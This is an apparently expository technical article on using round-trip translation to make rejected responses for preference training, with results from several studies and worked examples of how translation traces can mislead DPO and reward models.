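| The sun never lights half of the moon | 7/8 | 5/7 | 3/6 | 2/5 | 0.59 |

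The false sentence gets the higher score because it changes only one word. Both versions would pass the filter.

The upper limit removes pairs that are too similar to teach anything about style. For translation models trained on preference pairs, *X-ALMA* (2024) notes that when the two texts are nearly the same, their rewards are too, so the loss stays close to its starting value. Penalizing the rejected text can also penalize most of the words it shares with the chosen one, which may push the model away from the style it is supposed to learn.

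The datasets that remained after filtering were fairly small.

| | Essays | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Training pairs | 10,050 | 4,281 |
| Test pairs | 4,950 | 2,109 |
| Average length of chosen response | 564 tokens | 185 tokens |
| Average length of rejected response | 523 tokens | 176 tokens |
| Average BLEU | 0.29 | 0.46 |

The rejected responses were 7% shorter for essays and 5% shorter for questions. Guo and colleagues suggest that models tend to use common words, which break into fewer tokens (the words and word fragments that a language model processes). Whatever the cause, length differs systematically between chosen and rejected responses, so a scorer could use it as well as wording to tell them apart.

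They then trained two chat models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2-7B, with DPO. In their earlier tests of six models, Llama had written the most natural Chinese and Qwen2 some of the least natural. They used LoRA, which freezes a model's original weights and trains a small set of additional ones. They trained each model once on data it had translated itself and once on data the other had translated. Each training run took two to three hours on eight GPUs.

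### Measuring naturalness

Because people struggle to judge naturalness from single texts, Guo and colleagues compared large collections of texts. They call a model natural if a group of native speakers could have written its texts as a collection. They used two measures, and lower values are better on both.

Lexical divergence compares how often people and the model use each word. Let P be the word frequencies in human text, Q those in the model's text and M the average of the two. The measure is the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

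JSD = ½ D(P‖M) + ½ D(Q‖M), where D(P‖M) = Σ P(w) log( P(w) / M(w) )

The sum runs over all words w. Suppose a language had only two words, and native writers used the first word 80% of the time while the model used each word half the time. With base-2 logarithms, the divergence would be 0.073, or 7.3 on the percentage scale that Guo and colleagues use. That scale runs from 0 for identical word frequencies to 100 for texts with no words in common.

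Syntactic divergence compares sentence structure. Software first draws each sentence as a tree that links every word to the words it depends on. Each word starts with its part of speech as a label. In two further rounds, the software expands each label with those of the neighboring words. In "he was named", for example, "named" starts as a verb and then becomes a verb linked to a pronoun and an auxiliary. The similarity K of two sentences is the number of labels that match across all the rounds, rescaled to between 0 and 1. The divergence, known as the squared maximum mean discrepancy, is then

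MMD² = average K(human, human) + average K(model, model) − 2 × average K(human, model)

If those averages were 0.50, 0.56 and 0.48, the result would be 0.10, or 10%. It is larger when human and model sentences each resemble others in their own group more than they resemble sentences in the other group.

Two separate samples of human-written Chinese Wikipedia text had a lexical divergence of 25.91 and a syntactic divergence of 2.93 from each other. Llama-3.1's descriptions of the same kind of topics scored 33.29 and 10.32 against the human text. Relative to the size of each baseline, the model was much closer to human writing in vocabulary than in grammar.

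### What the training changed

This table gives both divergences before and after training, along with accuracy on CMMLU, a Chinese multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Task and measure | Llama before | Llama, own data | Llama, Qwen's data | Qwen2 before | Qwen2, Llama's data | Qwen2, own data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essays, lexical | 34.89 | 35.06 | 34.56 | 41.45 | 40.58 | 40.60 |
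| Essays, syntactic | 12.63 | 12.59 | 11.75 | 22.66 | 21.46 | 22.41 |
| Essays, CMMLU | 55.38 | 55.62 | 55.61 | 80.08 | 80.29 | 80.36 |
| Questions, lexical | 28.05 | 28.01 | 28.04 | 28.09 | 27.58 | 26.92 |
| Questions, syntactic | 12.19 | 9.44 | 9.79 | 12.25 | 10.78 | 11.19 |
| Questions, CMMLU | 55.38 | 55.47 | 55.47 | 80.08 | 80.47 | 80.49 |

Guo and colleagues describe the gains in naturalness as consistent, and divergence from human usage fell in 15 of the 16 comparisons. The exception is Llama's vocabulary in essays, which diverged slightly more when the model trained on its own data.

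Many of the improvements are too small to mean much. When Guo and colleagues recalculated their measures on ten random samples, the results varied within 5%. If that means 5% of the value, every lexical change in the table is within that variation, even the largest, from 28.09 to 26.92. Six of the eight syntactic changes are bigger than 5%. The clearest is Llama's 23% fall on questions, from 12.19 to 9.44. The evidence therefore supports better grammar, especially in answers to questions, but is weak for vocabulary. The table also has only one result for each combination of model and data, so it doesn't show how much the results would vary if the team repeated the training.

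Neither source of translations was clearly better. Llama's grammar improved more on questions after training on its own data, and more on essays after training on Qwen's. CMMLU scores rose by less than half a point, which mainly shows that the training didn't make the models worse at the test.

Guo and colleagues also made rejected responses by paraphrasing, where the model rewrote the Chinese text without translating it. Round-trip translation did slightly better, which they attribute to stronger translationese. They don't report the scores for paraphrasing, so the size of the advantage is unknown. The comparison is still useful because it changes how the rejected responses are made while starting from the same originals.

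Guo and colleagues did not run a more important comparison, fine-tuning the same models on the chosen responses alone. DPO shows the model thousands of native Chinese essays and answers as chosen responses, and some of the gain may come from that exposure. Without that comparison, it's hard to say how much the translated rejected responses contributed.

They ran the training experiments only in Chinese and measured the form of the language, not its meaning. They also warn that using the method on tasks that demand more knowledge could alter what the model has learned and lead it to fabricate more facts.

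### Translating only one way

In *RLHF Can Speak Many Languages*, Dang, Kreutzer and colleagues (2024) used translated responses differently. They were training Aya 23 8B, an open model from Cohere that covers 23 languages. Earlier projects had mostly translated English preference pairs, so the chosen and rejected responses both contained translationese. Models from one such project, Okapi, performed worse than newer models that had no preference training. Dang and colleagues suspected that poor translated data was part of the reason.

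Dang and colleagues hoped to steer Aya away from translationese by training it on pairs of responses, one translated and one written directly in the target language. They took about 50,000 English prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations, and used NLLB to translate them into the other 22 languages. Cohere's Command, which was mainly good at English, answered the English prompts, and the researchers translated its answers. Command R+, which Cohere had trained for many languages, answered directly in the target language.

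Unlike Guo and colleagues, the researchers didn't fix the labels in advance. A Cohere reward model scored both responses and ranked the translated one lower in 91% of cases. This supports the assumption that translated text is usually worse, but the responses also came from different models, and Command R+ was the stronger multilingual model. Isolating the effect of translation would require translated and direct answers from the same model.

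The largest version of the dataset had 220,000 prompts in languages other than English, 10,000 in each of 22 languages. At a 9% disagreement rate, labelling every translated answer as rejected would have contradicted the reward model on about 20,000 of them. Some of these were probably the reward model's mistakes, since it agreed with GPT-4 Turbo on only 87.3% of a sample of similar answers.

Ordinary data augmentation, where developers alter a text and keep its label, has a similar problem. Bayer and colleagues call the probability that the label is still correct its "safety", and note that developers who know this probability can build it into the label. If they did this for a preference pair whose label was 91% certain, the Bradley-Terry loss would be lowest at a score gap of log(0.91 / 0.09), or 2.3, and a wider gap would increase the loss.

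Dang and colleagues trained one version of Aya with DPO on the stored pairs and another with RLOO, a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes new responses during training and the reward model scores them. GPT-4 Turbo compared each trained model with the original Aya on 200 test prompts per language. The table gives the trained models' average win and loss percentages across all 23 languages; the remaining comparisons were ties.

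| Training data | DPO wins / losses | RLOO wins / losses |
|---|---|---|
| English only, 50,000 prompts | 43.3 / 40.6 | 46.4 / 38.9 |
| Five languages, 50,000 prompts | 43.8 / 39.1 | 54.4 / 35.8 |
| 23 languages, 50,000 prompts | 47.0 / 37.1 | 54.0 / 38.0 |
| 23 languages, 230,000 prompts | 50.2 / 39.0 | 53.4 / 37.0 |

The best result, a 54.4% win rate, came from RLOO, which didn't train on the translated rejected responses, so it is little evidence of their effect. DPO did train on them, and its lead over the original model grew from 2.7 points with English data to 9.9 points with the same amount of data in 23 languages. The English pairs contained no translated answers, so this is consistent with the idea that the contrast with translated answers helps. But the multilingual data also trained Aya in the languages of the test, which could explain the gain even if the contrast had no effect.

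DPO also raised Aya's win rates against competing models, from 62.1% to 67.7% against Gemma 1.1, from 66.6% to 71.0% against Llama 3, and from 69.0% to 74.7% against Mistral. These comparisons measured overall quality. Dang and colleagues didn't measure whether Aya's text contained less translationese, so their main reason for pairing translated answers with direct ones remains a plausible hypothesis.

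### The case for round trips

The strongest argument for round-trip translation is that it provides a label that is hard to get otherwise. Annotators can hardly judge naturalness from single responses, so paying for more human comparisons might produce a lot of noise. With a native text and its round-trip translation, the developer already knows which one a native speaker wrote. For training a model to write more like native speakers, that knowledge may be more reliable than anyone's opinion about a single pair.

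The method also keeps the content of the two responses roughly the same, so they differ mainly in wording and grammar, the things the developer wants to change. A rejected response from a weaker model would usually differ in facts, level of detail and organization too.

Round trips can also target a specific fault. When Chinese text is translated into English and back, the translator tends to carry English patterns into the Chinese. If a model translates its own training data, some of those patterns are likely to appear in its normal answers too, so DPO lowers the probability of habits the model really has.

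The method is also cheap. Guo and colleagues made 21,390 pairs across the training and test sets. At $1 per comparison, human labels for that many pairs would cost more than $21,000. Round-trip translation needed only two translations per response, and models with 7 or 8 billion parameters were good enough to produce them. It did not require a stronger model to write the responses or a reward model that works in Chinese.

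The method can't supply the native text it needs. Guo and colleagues considered extending their experiment to French using Aya, a multilingual dataset with responses from native speakers. After they removed short responses, only 958 French examples remained, too few for training and evaluation.

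## Where round-trip translation goes wrong

The argument for round trips assumes that the translator changes only the wording of a response, and that the new wording is worse. A constructed example shows how both assumptions can fail. Someone asks when to arrive at a museum, and the chosen response, by a British writer, is:

> Get there by half nine, before the coach parties turn up. You can't buy tickets at the door, so book online with the code MAY10.

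A translator might turn this into German as follows:

> Seien Sie bis halb neun da, bevor die Reisegruppen kommen. An der Tür können Sie keine Karten kaufen, buchen Sie also online mit dem Code MAI10.

The return trip then gives the rejected response:

> Be there by half past eight, before the tour groups arrive. You cannot buy tickets at the door, so book online with the code MAI10.

| Original | After the round trip | Kind of change |
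|---|---|---|
| Get there | Be there | Harmless |
| coach parties | tour groups | Harmless |
| turn up | arrive | Stylistic: less casual |
| can't | cannot | Stylistic: more formal |
| half nine | half past eight | Factual: an hour too early |
| MAY10 | MAI10 | Factual: the code no longer works |

In British English "half nine" means 9:30, but the German "halb neun" means 8:30. The first step translated the phrase word for word. The second step translated the German correctly but couldn't fix the mistake because it had only the German text.

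The rejected label is correct here, but mainly because the response contains two factual errors, which are unrelated to how natural its English is. A reader who doesn't know the museum would probably miss both. The pair's BLEU score of 0.49 is also well within the range that Guo and colleagues accepted. Without the errors, only four small changes would remain, and it would be hard to say which response was better.

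### Good translators may do no harm

Translation models make fewer mistakes in languages for which they have plenty of training text. In *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss*, Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge (2026) measured how much repeated translation degrades texts. They had 22 versions of current language models translate 200 English texts through a chain of four languages and back into English, and repeated this for eight chains. An LLM judge compared each result with the original and deducted 1 point for a minor error such as awkward phrasing, 5 for a major change of meaning and 25 for a critical error such as invented content. A text passed if it scored at least 80.

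Three of the chains used only well-resourced languages, such as Romanian, Hungarian, German and Polish. On these, Gemini 3 Flash passed 97.0% of the time, and the three best open models 89 to 90%. Each text went through five translations. A round trip for a preference pair needs only two, so it should usually do less damage.

A text can pass even when round-trip translation has damaged it. If scores start at 100, as is usual with this system, a text with four major errors still passes. So does a text that is accurate but stiff throughout, because the system deducts so few points for awkward phrasing. The pass rate therefore shows how often the meaning broadly survived, but doesn't show whether the wording got worse.

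Skorobogat and colleagues read some of the results and noticed that when an intermediate translation was awkward or too literal, the stronger models often kept the awkwardness. They attribute this to the instruction to translate faithfully. A very good translator could therefore still produce translationese, although reading examples doesn't show how often this happens.

Other changes make no difference to quality. In *Conciseness*, Stahlberg, Kumar and colleagues (2022) used round trips to train models that shorten sentences. They made 169 million pairs from news sentences for each of four pivot languages, and found that the translator often only replaced a word with a synonym, such as "almost" with "nearly". Most of their trained models made such swaps in about one sentence in ten. In a preference dataset, this swap would teach the scorer that "almost" is better than "nearly".

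The labels are difficult to check by hand. Guo and colleagues' annotators struggled to judge naturalness from single texts. If 55% of native speakers would prefer the original in a pair, a developer would need about 400 votes on that pair for the result to be two standard errors above 50%. Spreading those votes over 400 pairs could show that the originals are better on average, but it would provide very little information about which labels are wrong.

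A correctly labeled pair may also be of little use if its two texts are nearly the same. Bayer and colleagues describe a similar problem in text classification, where altered copies of a text often don't help large pretrained models because the models already treat the copies and the original alike.

### The translation can change the meaning

A pivot language may not mark a distinction that the original makes, or the translator may misread a phrase that resembles one in the other language but means something different. For example, "You don't have to take it with food" becomes "Sie müssen es nicht mit dem Essen einnehmen" in German. A careless translator may read "müssen nicht" as "must not" and return "You must not take it with food", which turns a permission into a prohibition. Bayer and colleagues give a simpler example from data augmentation, where adding "not" to a text can reverse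 its sentiment and make its old label wrong.

Names and titles can change too. One of Stahlberg and colleagues' models rewrote the song title "Helplessly Hoping" as "Helpless Hoping". A paraphrasing system they tested for comparison, trained on machine-translated sentences, changed "sided with" to "sailed with" in a sentence about a group that supported the Northern States in the American Civil War. Both errors come from trained models rather than directly from round trips, so they are only indirect evidence of what the training pairs contained. But Stahlberg and colleagues also list changed meaning as a known fault of the round-trip pairs themselves.

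A translator can also leave out a sentence or add something that wasn't in the original. Skorobogat and colleagues report both in their results. These are probably the most damaging changes in long responses, because a reader who sees only the fluent new version has no reason to suspect that anything is missing.

Round-trip translation damages some kinds of writing much more than others. The table gives pass rates averaged across all models and all eight chains. The last five rows come from a separate set of 60 passages that Skorobogat and colleagues wrote or chose to be hard to translate.

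| Kind of text | Average pass rate |
|---|---|
| Texts testing basic meaning and logical implication | 61.5% |
| Humanities abstracts | 49.8% |
| Science and technology abstracts | 48.8% |
| Informal language and slang | 30.8% |
| Hard set: physical words for abstract ideas ("a heavy decision") | 54.8% |
| Hard set: complicated or misleading sentence structure | 39.9% |
| Hard set: words with several meanings | 39.2% |
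| Hard set: shifts between formal and casual language | 37.5% |
| Hard set: idioms and cultural metaphors | 35.3% |

These averages include weak models and languages with little training text, so they are too pessimistic for a good translator working through German. The ranking still shows that a round trip is most likely to change the content of casual, idiomatic writing, which is the kind a developer would most want as an example of natural language.

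Round-trip translation can damage code and formatting. A translator may translate a variable name or replace straight quotation marks with curly ones, which can stop a program from running. It may also merge the items of a list into a paragraph, which can make an answer harder to follow. Clark and colleagues removed blocks of code from their texts and replaced shorter snippets, file paths and web addresses with a placeholder word, so their results don't show how translation affects code.

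When round-trip translation changes the meaning, the rejected response contains both a factual error and a stylistic one, but the pair has only one label. This may be acceptable if the developer wants a general measure of quality. It is a problem if the pairs are supposed to teach natural wording, because the responses in some pairs then differ mainly in facts such as opening times and discount codes.

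### The new version may be easier to read

Translation tends to replace unusual wording with common wording. Clark and colleagues cite earlier research showing that translation reduces the variety of vocabulary and grammar and removes traces of the author's style. This probably makes a lively human essay worse, but it may improve convoluted text.

Text from recent language models often seems to fall into the second group, since translating it into Japanese and back removed rare word pairs and other difficult features. The translation also made three-word sequences more predictable and removed many sentences in which an inanimate subject does something that normally requires a living one, such as "The whole conversation is eating its own tail."

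The change in relative clauses was particularly clear. English allows both "the book the professor wrote" and "the book that the professor wrote". The models used the shorter form more often than the translations did and the longer form less often. Putting "that" back adds a word but shows the reader where the clause begins.

The effect was weaker in essays than in chat and coding sessions, perhaps because each essay answered a single prompt while the other texts came from long conversations. In the essays, the distance between grammatically related words stayed the same or grew slightly, and the number of long noun strings changed significantly for only two of the 14 models. Within Olmo 3, a family of small open models, the effect was smallest for the basic version and largest for the version trained to reason.

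Without tests on readers or reward models, we can only infer that some round-trip translations would deserve the chosen label. That inference also depends on the two versions having the same meaning, which Clark and colleagues assumed but didn't measure. If the translator dropped a detail from a sentence, the sentence would look easier on their measures but be less informative.

The inference is even weaker for pairs like Guo and colleagues', where people wrote the originals, because Clark and colleagues translated only model-written text. The models whose text changed least were also the closest to student essays on several measures, which suggests that human writing would change less. The problem may also shrink as developers improve their models' prose. Claude Opus 5.5 used fewer of the difficult features than its predecessor, Opus 5, in 19 of 21 comparisons.

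### The same recipe does different damage in different languages

Skorobogat and colleagues' results show why using one translator and one set of filters throughout a multilingual dataset can fail badly. The table gives pass rates for six of their models. The African chain runs through Swahili, Arabic, Hausa and Amharic, and the South American chain through Portuguese, Quechua, Spanish and Guarani.

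| Model | Well-resourced chains | Medium-resource chains | African chain | South American chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97.0% | 94.7% | 78.5% | 40.0% |
| GLM-5, with reasoning | 89.8% | 80.0% | 30.5% | 7.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B, without reasoning | 89.0% | 81.3% | 60.0% | 4.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2-Exp, without reasoning | 81.3% | 57.7% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Qwen3 235B, without reasoning | 67.7% | 46.5% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
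| Qwen3 30B, without reasoning | 42.3% | 11.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Round-trip translation with Gemini through a well-resourced pivot language would produce many accurate rejected responses, including some almost as good as the originals. If a small model translated a poorly resourced language, most would be so badly broken that a scorer could reject them without learning anything subtle about the language. Both kinds would have the same label in the finished dataset.

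The chains exaggerate the damage from a round trip through one language. If each of the five translations had the same independent chance of ruining a text, Qwen3 30B's 42.3% pass rate would correspond to about 71% after two translations. In practice the chance will vary between steps, and one difficult language can cause most of the failures. The South American chain probably fails because of Quechua and Guarani, since Portuguese and Spanish have plenty of training text. A round trip through Portuguese alone should do much better than the table suggests, though one through Guarani could still do very badly.

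Round-trip translation can also work much better for some languages than for others with roughly as much training text. Gemma 4 passed 92.5% of the time on a chain of Chinese, Thai, Vietnamese and Tagalog, but only 61.5% on one of Icelandic, Swedish, Finnish and Lithuanian, although Skorobogat and colleagues put both chains in the medium-resource group.

These figures are also hard to apply to preference data because the benchmark starts and ends in English, so the judge only has to compare two English texts. A developer making pairs in Hausa would translate from Hausa into English and back, and would then need a judge that understands Hausa well. The damage from round trips is therefore hardest to detect in the languages where it is worst.

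### Translators make different mistakes from chatbots

Round-trip translation can introduce errors that a chatbot would rarely make, because a translator rewords a finished answer, while a chatbot has to decide how to answer a question. In the museum example, a chatbot might give the wrong opening time, recommend a museum that has closed or add three paragraphs about local restaurants, but it would be very unlikely to write the discount code as "MAI10" in an English response. A rejected response with that error teaches the chatbot to avoid something it would almost never do, and doesn't correct its more common faults.

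The translator's mistakes and the model's do overlap when the aim is natural wording. Guo and colleagues found that Llama 3.1's Chinese overused both the passive and adjectives joined by a word for "and". These joined adjectives appeared 22 times in their sample, compared with 4 in native Chinese and 37 in native English. A translator working from English is likely to carry over the same pattern, so its mistake would match one the model makes.

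The match may be poor for other patterns. The sequence of preposition, determiner, noun and preposition, as in "at the end of", appeared 300 times in native English, 3 times in native Chinese and 22 times in Llama's Chinese. If the round trip produced this pattern much more than 22 times, the rejected responses would exaggerate the model's accent. Counting the same patterns in the round-trip translations would show whether they do.

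Guo and colleagues found no consistent advantage in having the trained model do its own translating, which could make the translation mistakes more like those the model makes when answering users. Both of their translators were general chat models, so the experiment doesn't show how a dedicated translation system would have compared. When the trained model translates, it also works from a source text that it doesn't have when answering a user, so its mistakes may differ between the two tasks.

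### Length and sentence boundaries shift

A translator may split a long sentence in two or add a new one. Clark and colleagues repeated their round trips with a second pivot, Russian, and a second translator, Google's TranslateGemma, and counted how often one English sentence came back as two or more. The last column estimates how often this would happen at least once in a ten-sentence response, assuming each sentence has the same independent chance.

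| Translator | Pivot | Sentences that came back as more than one | Ten-sentence responses with at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLLB-200 | Russian | 0.8% | 8% |
| NLLB-200 | Japanese | 2.4% | 22% |
| TranslateGemma | Russian | 3.0% | 26% |
| TranslateGemma | Japanese | 14.1% | 78% |

The number of extra sentence breaks depends heavily on the translator. With TranslateGemma and Japanese, most rejected responses of this length would have at least one, even if the translator preserved every fact, while few would with NLLB and Russian. Clark and colleagues translated one sentence at a time, so these figures don't measure how often a translator would also merge sentences when given the whole response.

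Larger failures also occur. When Clark and colleagues compared the lengths of the original and translated responses, they excluded lines that came back at less than half or more than twice their original length. A translator can produce such a line by dropping a clause, repeating text or adding an explanation. If a developer keeps these lines, length will be the most obvious difference in some pairs.

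Stahlberg and colleagues found that they couldn't easily control the change in length. In their pairs, the shorter sentence had on average 5% fewer words than the longer one with German as the pivot, 6% with French, 7% with Russian and 12% with Japanese. The team always treated the longer sentence as the one to improve, whichever version had gone through the translator, so these figures don't show whether translation tended to shorten or lengthen sentences.

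When the translation came out shorter, they therefore used it as the better sentence and the human original as the worse one. This reverses the usual labels in round-trip preference data. They fine-tuned a T5 language model only on these pairs, and it got the highest overall score of the nine systems they compared on both of their tests against human rewrites. For a developer who wants concise writing, at least some of the translations would belong on the chosen side.

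## What the scorer learns from flawed negatives

Some round-trip translations are worse than the originals, as the rejected label implies, but some are as good and a few are better. How much the wrong labels degrade a scorer depends on whether anything in the text predicts which labels are wrong.

### Labels that are wrong at random

Suppose one response in each pair is always better, and an annotator picks the wrong one in a share e of the pairs, at random. Let d be the score of the better response minus the score of the worse one. The average Bradley-Terry loss is

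loss(d) = −(1 − e) log σ(d) − e log σ(−d)

where the first term comes from the correct labels and the second from the wrong ones. The slope of this curve is σ(d) − (1 − e), so the loss is lowest where σ(d) = 1 − e. That gives

d = ln( (1 − e) / e )

| Share of wrong labels (e) | Best score gap | Lowest average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2.94 | 0.20 |
| 0.10 | 2.20 | 0.33 |
| 0.20 | 1.39 | 0.50 |
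| 0.30 | 0.85 | 0.61 |
| 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.67 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 0.69 |

When one label in five is wrong, the best score gap between the two responses is 1.39. This gives the better response an 80% chance of winning, which is how often the labels favor it. Random errors shrink the gap but don't reverse it unless more than half the labels are wrong, so the scorer can still rank responses correctly.

Random errors are also fairly easy to notice. At e = 0.2, the loss can't fall below 0.50 unless the scorer memorizes individual pairs. A developer who sees the loss level off there has reason to suspect the labels.

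### Labels that the trace predicts

In round-trip data, the label depends only on which text went through the translator. Traces of translation therefore predict the label in every pair, even when the translated text is better.

A scorer with just two weights is enough to show what follows:

r = a × q + b × t

Here q is the quality of a response, and t is 1 if the response has a translation trace and 0 if it doesn't. Training sets a and b. Every chosen response has t = 0 and every rejected one has t = 1, so the score gap in a pair is

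gap = a × (q_chosen − q_rejected) − b

Making b more negative widens the gap in every pair, while raising a widens it only in pairs where the label is right. When the rejected translation is the better response, q_chosen − q_rejected is negative, so raising a reduces the gap.

Let w be the gradient weight, which is one minus the probability that the scorer gives to the label. Each pair then pushes the two weights in proportion to

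push on a = w × (q_chosen − q_rejected)

push on b = −w

Suppose the two responses always differ by one unit of quality, and the translation is the worse one in 80% of pairs. Both weights start at zero, so w is 0.5 for every pair. The average push on a is 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.3 and the push on b is −0.5, so from the first step the scorer changes its weight on the trace more than its weight on quality.

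As b falls, w shrinks and both pushes weaken. At b = −4, w is about 0.02. Even if a were still zero, the average push on it would be 0.011, less than a twentieth of its starting value. Further training drives the loss towards zero by lowering b, while a levels off at about 0.7 instead of the 1.39 it would have reached without the trace.

The museum question illustrates the harm. The visitor should arrive at half past nine. One answer gives the right time in the translator's stiff wording: "Be there by half past nine, before the tour groups arrive." The other sounds native but gives a time that is an hour too early: "Get there by half eight, before the coach parties turn up."

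Suppose training stopped at a = 0.5 and b = −4, and the correct answer is one unit better than the other answer. The correct answer's score minus the other's is 0.5 − 4 = −3.5, so the scorer gives the correct answer a probability of σ(−3.5) = 0.029. The correct answer would need to be 8 units better for the two scores to be equal. If a were 0.7 and the correct answer were still one unit better, its probability would be only 0.036.

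The next table compares this scorer with one that uses quality alone, on the same pairs with 20% wrong labels.

| | Quality only (a = 1.39, b = 0) | Quality and trace (a = 0.5, b = −4) |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 0.50 | 0.015 |
| Agrees with the label | 80% | 100% |
| Picks the better response | 100% | 80% |
| Picks the better response when it is the translation | 100% | 0% |

Held-out pairs made by the same procedure would have the same trace and the same kind of wrong labels, so a developer who compared the two scorers on those pairs would keep the worse one.

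Some damage remains even when neither response has a trace. The b term then cancels, and one unit of quality adds 0.5 points to the score instead of 1.39. The better response still scores higher, but with a predicted probability of winning of 62% instead of 80%. A mild preference for long answers could outweigh a gap that small.

In real training, traces vary in strength, and a good translator may leave only a faint one. Developers also usually stop training after a few passes through the data, which limits how far b can fall.

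Checking the labels also limits it. The reward model that Dang and colleagues used ranked the translated answer lower in 91% of pairs. In each of the remaining pairs, lowering b raises the loss.

### From two weights to a full reward model

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, derive a similar result for reward models of normal size. They assume that training changes only the final layer, which turns the model's internal state into a score. If h is the internal state for a response, one training step on a pair changes the score of some new response by

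change = η × w × ⟨h_new, h_chosen − h_rejected⟩

where η is the step size, w is the gradient weight, and the angle brackets measure how closely two vectors align. The new response gains if its internal state is more like the chosen response's than the rejected one's.

If the internal state encodes whether a text sounds translated, the difference h_chosen − h_rejected will contain a similar "not translated" component in every round-trip pair. Components for particular topics and facts vary between pairs and partly cancel over many steps, but this one accumulates. Razin and colleagues didn't study translated negatives, so the last step is an inference from their formula.

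### What happens when chosen and rejected come from different sources

None of the studies below trained a reward model on round-trip negatives. The closest experiments are Guo and colleagues' DPO runs, since a DPO model has an implicit reward. But Guo and colleagues measured how the trained models wrote, not how they would rank two answers. Other evidence comes from preference pairs whose chosen and rejected responses had different sources, and from tests of already trained reward models on reworded text.

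In *More is Less*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned six open models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, on general and safety examples. They then trained each model with DPO on preference data for 10,000 safety-related prompts, varying where the responses and labels came from.

To test the models, they collected 100 responses from each to AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests. GPT-4o rated each response's harmfulness from 1 to 5, and a 5 counted as a successful attack. The table averages their results over the six models.

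| Chosen response | Rejected response | Source of the label | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own | The model's own | Reward model | 14% |
| From a pool of 11 models | From the same pool | Reward model | 22% |
| From a pool of six small models | From the same pool | Reward model | 28% |
| From the original dataset | From the original dataset | People | 26% |
| GPT-4o's | The model's own | Assumed | 54% |
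| A larger open model's | The model's own | Assumed | 55% |
| Human-chosen, from the original dataset | The model's own | Assumed | 57% |

The three datasets with assumed labels did by far the worst. The training loss fell almost to zero within the first few steps on the GPT-4o pairs, but fell slowly on the model's own pairs. A linear classifier could also separate GPT-4o's responses from the model's own with almost no overlap. We would expect this from the two-weight scorer, with the author's style in place of the translation trace.

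Wang and colleagues conclude that the models learned superficial differences in style instead of safety. But their table also suggests that the labels matter a great deal. Using a reward model to choose from a mixed pool lowered the attack success rate to 22 or 28%, so mixing sources can't explain all the harm.

Some assumed labels were probably wrong. The models had already had safety training, so a model's own response to a harmful request may have been a sensible refusal. Labeling that refusal as rejected would teach the model to refuse less. The gap between the 14% result and the results for the two mixed pools is therefore better evidence about mixing sources than the much larger gap between 14% and 54%.

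The researchers looked for the shortcut by removing three possible causes from the pairs with human-chosen responses. Attack success was 51% before any changes. Matching the average length of the two sides gave 49%, removing stray formatting marks gave 60%, and keeping only pairs with equal relevance scores gave 53%. With 100 test responses, each figure has a standard error of about 5 points, so none of these changes is clear evidence of an effect.

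Balancing the lengths of round-trip pairs may therefore not be enough to fix them. The classifier could use many small differences at once, and enough of these may remain after the obvious ones are removed.

The damage also didn't show up on ordinary benchmarks. Llama-3.1-8B averaged between 56 and 58% on five tests of knowledge and reasoning, whichever general-purpose preference data it trained on. That experiment used UltraFeedback prompts, so it doesn't show how the safety-trained models would have scored. Still, it is a reason not to take much comfort from the steady CMMLU scores in Guo and colleagues' experiment, since a knowledge test isn't designed to measure what a model has learned about style or safety.

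The size of the safety gain depends on how it is measured. Wang and colleagues also report a measure that checks responses for set refusal phrases. On that measure, Llama-2-7B had an attack success rate of 66% when trained on its own responses, slightly worse than the 64% when trained on GPT-4o pairs. GPT-4o's ratings are probably more informative, because a model can give a harmless answer without using a standard refusal phrase.

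### Implicit rewards depend more on exact wording

A DPO model's implicit reward comes from the probabilities of the tokens in a response. If the chosen response has "can't" and the rejected one has "cannot", training directly changes the probabilities of those words. An ordinary reward model, which Razin and colleagues call explicit, scores an internal state that can represent both words similarly.

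Razin and colleagues show mathematically how this can make an implicit reward generalize badly. A training step that raises the score of a chosen response can lower the score of another response that means the same thing in different words. In a simplified setting with one-token responses, they prove that an implicit reward stays at 50% accuracy on words it never saw in training. An explicit reward model can do better if its internal states group words by meaning.

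They then ran a small experiment with statements about agreeable behavior. The chosen responses agreed with each statement ("In my view, the answer is yes"), and the rejected ones disagreed ("My judgement: no"). They trained both kinds of scorer on top of four language models with roughly 1 to 1.5 billion parameters.

Explicit reward models and implicit rewards both ranked the original responses perfectly. On paraphrases of those responses, such as "My response would be certainly" and "I lean toward nope", the explicit reward models still got every pair right, while the implicit rewards got only about 2% right.

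Scores that far below 50% mean the implicit rewards had the order backwards. Shared wording may be part of the reason. Two of the four rejected training responses began with "My", as did both paraphrases of agreement, so a scorer that had learned to mark down "My" would make this mistake.

In a more realistic test, the researchers trained both kinds of scorer on 2,000 UltraFeedback pairs, using six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They used GPT-4.1 to paraphrase both responses in each of 200 test pairs, or to translate both into French or Spanish.

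| Test pairs | Explicit reward model | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|
| Original English | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Paraphrased | 68.7% | 57.9% |
| French | 64.5% | 61.6% |
| Spanish | 66.2% | 61.2% |

The explicit reward models were more accurate on every version, which Razin and colleagues take as evidence that they are more robust to changes in wording. But translation lowered their accuracy more, by 10.7 points in French and 9.0 in Spanish, compared with 3.0 and 3.4 for the implicit rewards. Paraphrasing lowered accuracy by about the same amount for both kinds. The explicit models' higher accuracy therefore doesn't show that translation hurts them less.

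A second experiment gives stronger evidence. After training on RewardMATH, a set of mathematics pairs, explicit reward models and implicit rewards both reached about 97% accuracy on held-out pairs from the same set. On mathematics pairs from RewardBench, the explicit reward models reached 98.8% and the implicit rewards only 51.5%, hardly better than guessing. After training on UltraFeedback, however, the implicit rewards did better on programming, with 83.0% against 75.4%.

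The translation test is only an analogy for round-trip negatives. Both responses went through the translator, so a scorer couldn't use traces of translation to tell them apart. The test shows that changes in wording can disturb a learned preference, but it doesn't show that scorers penalize translated text.

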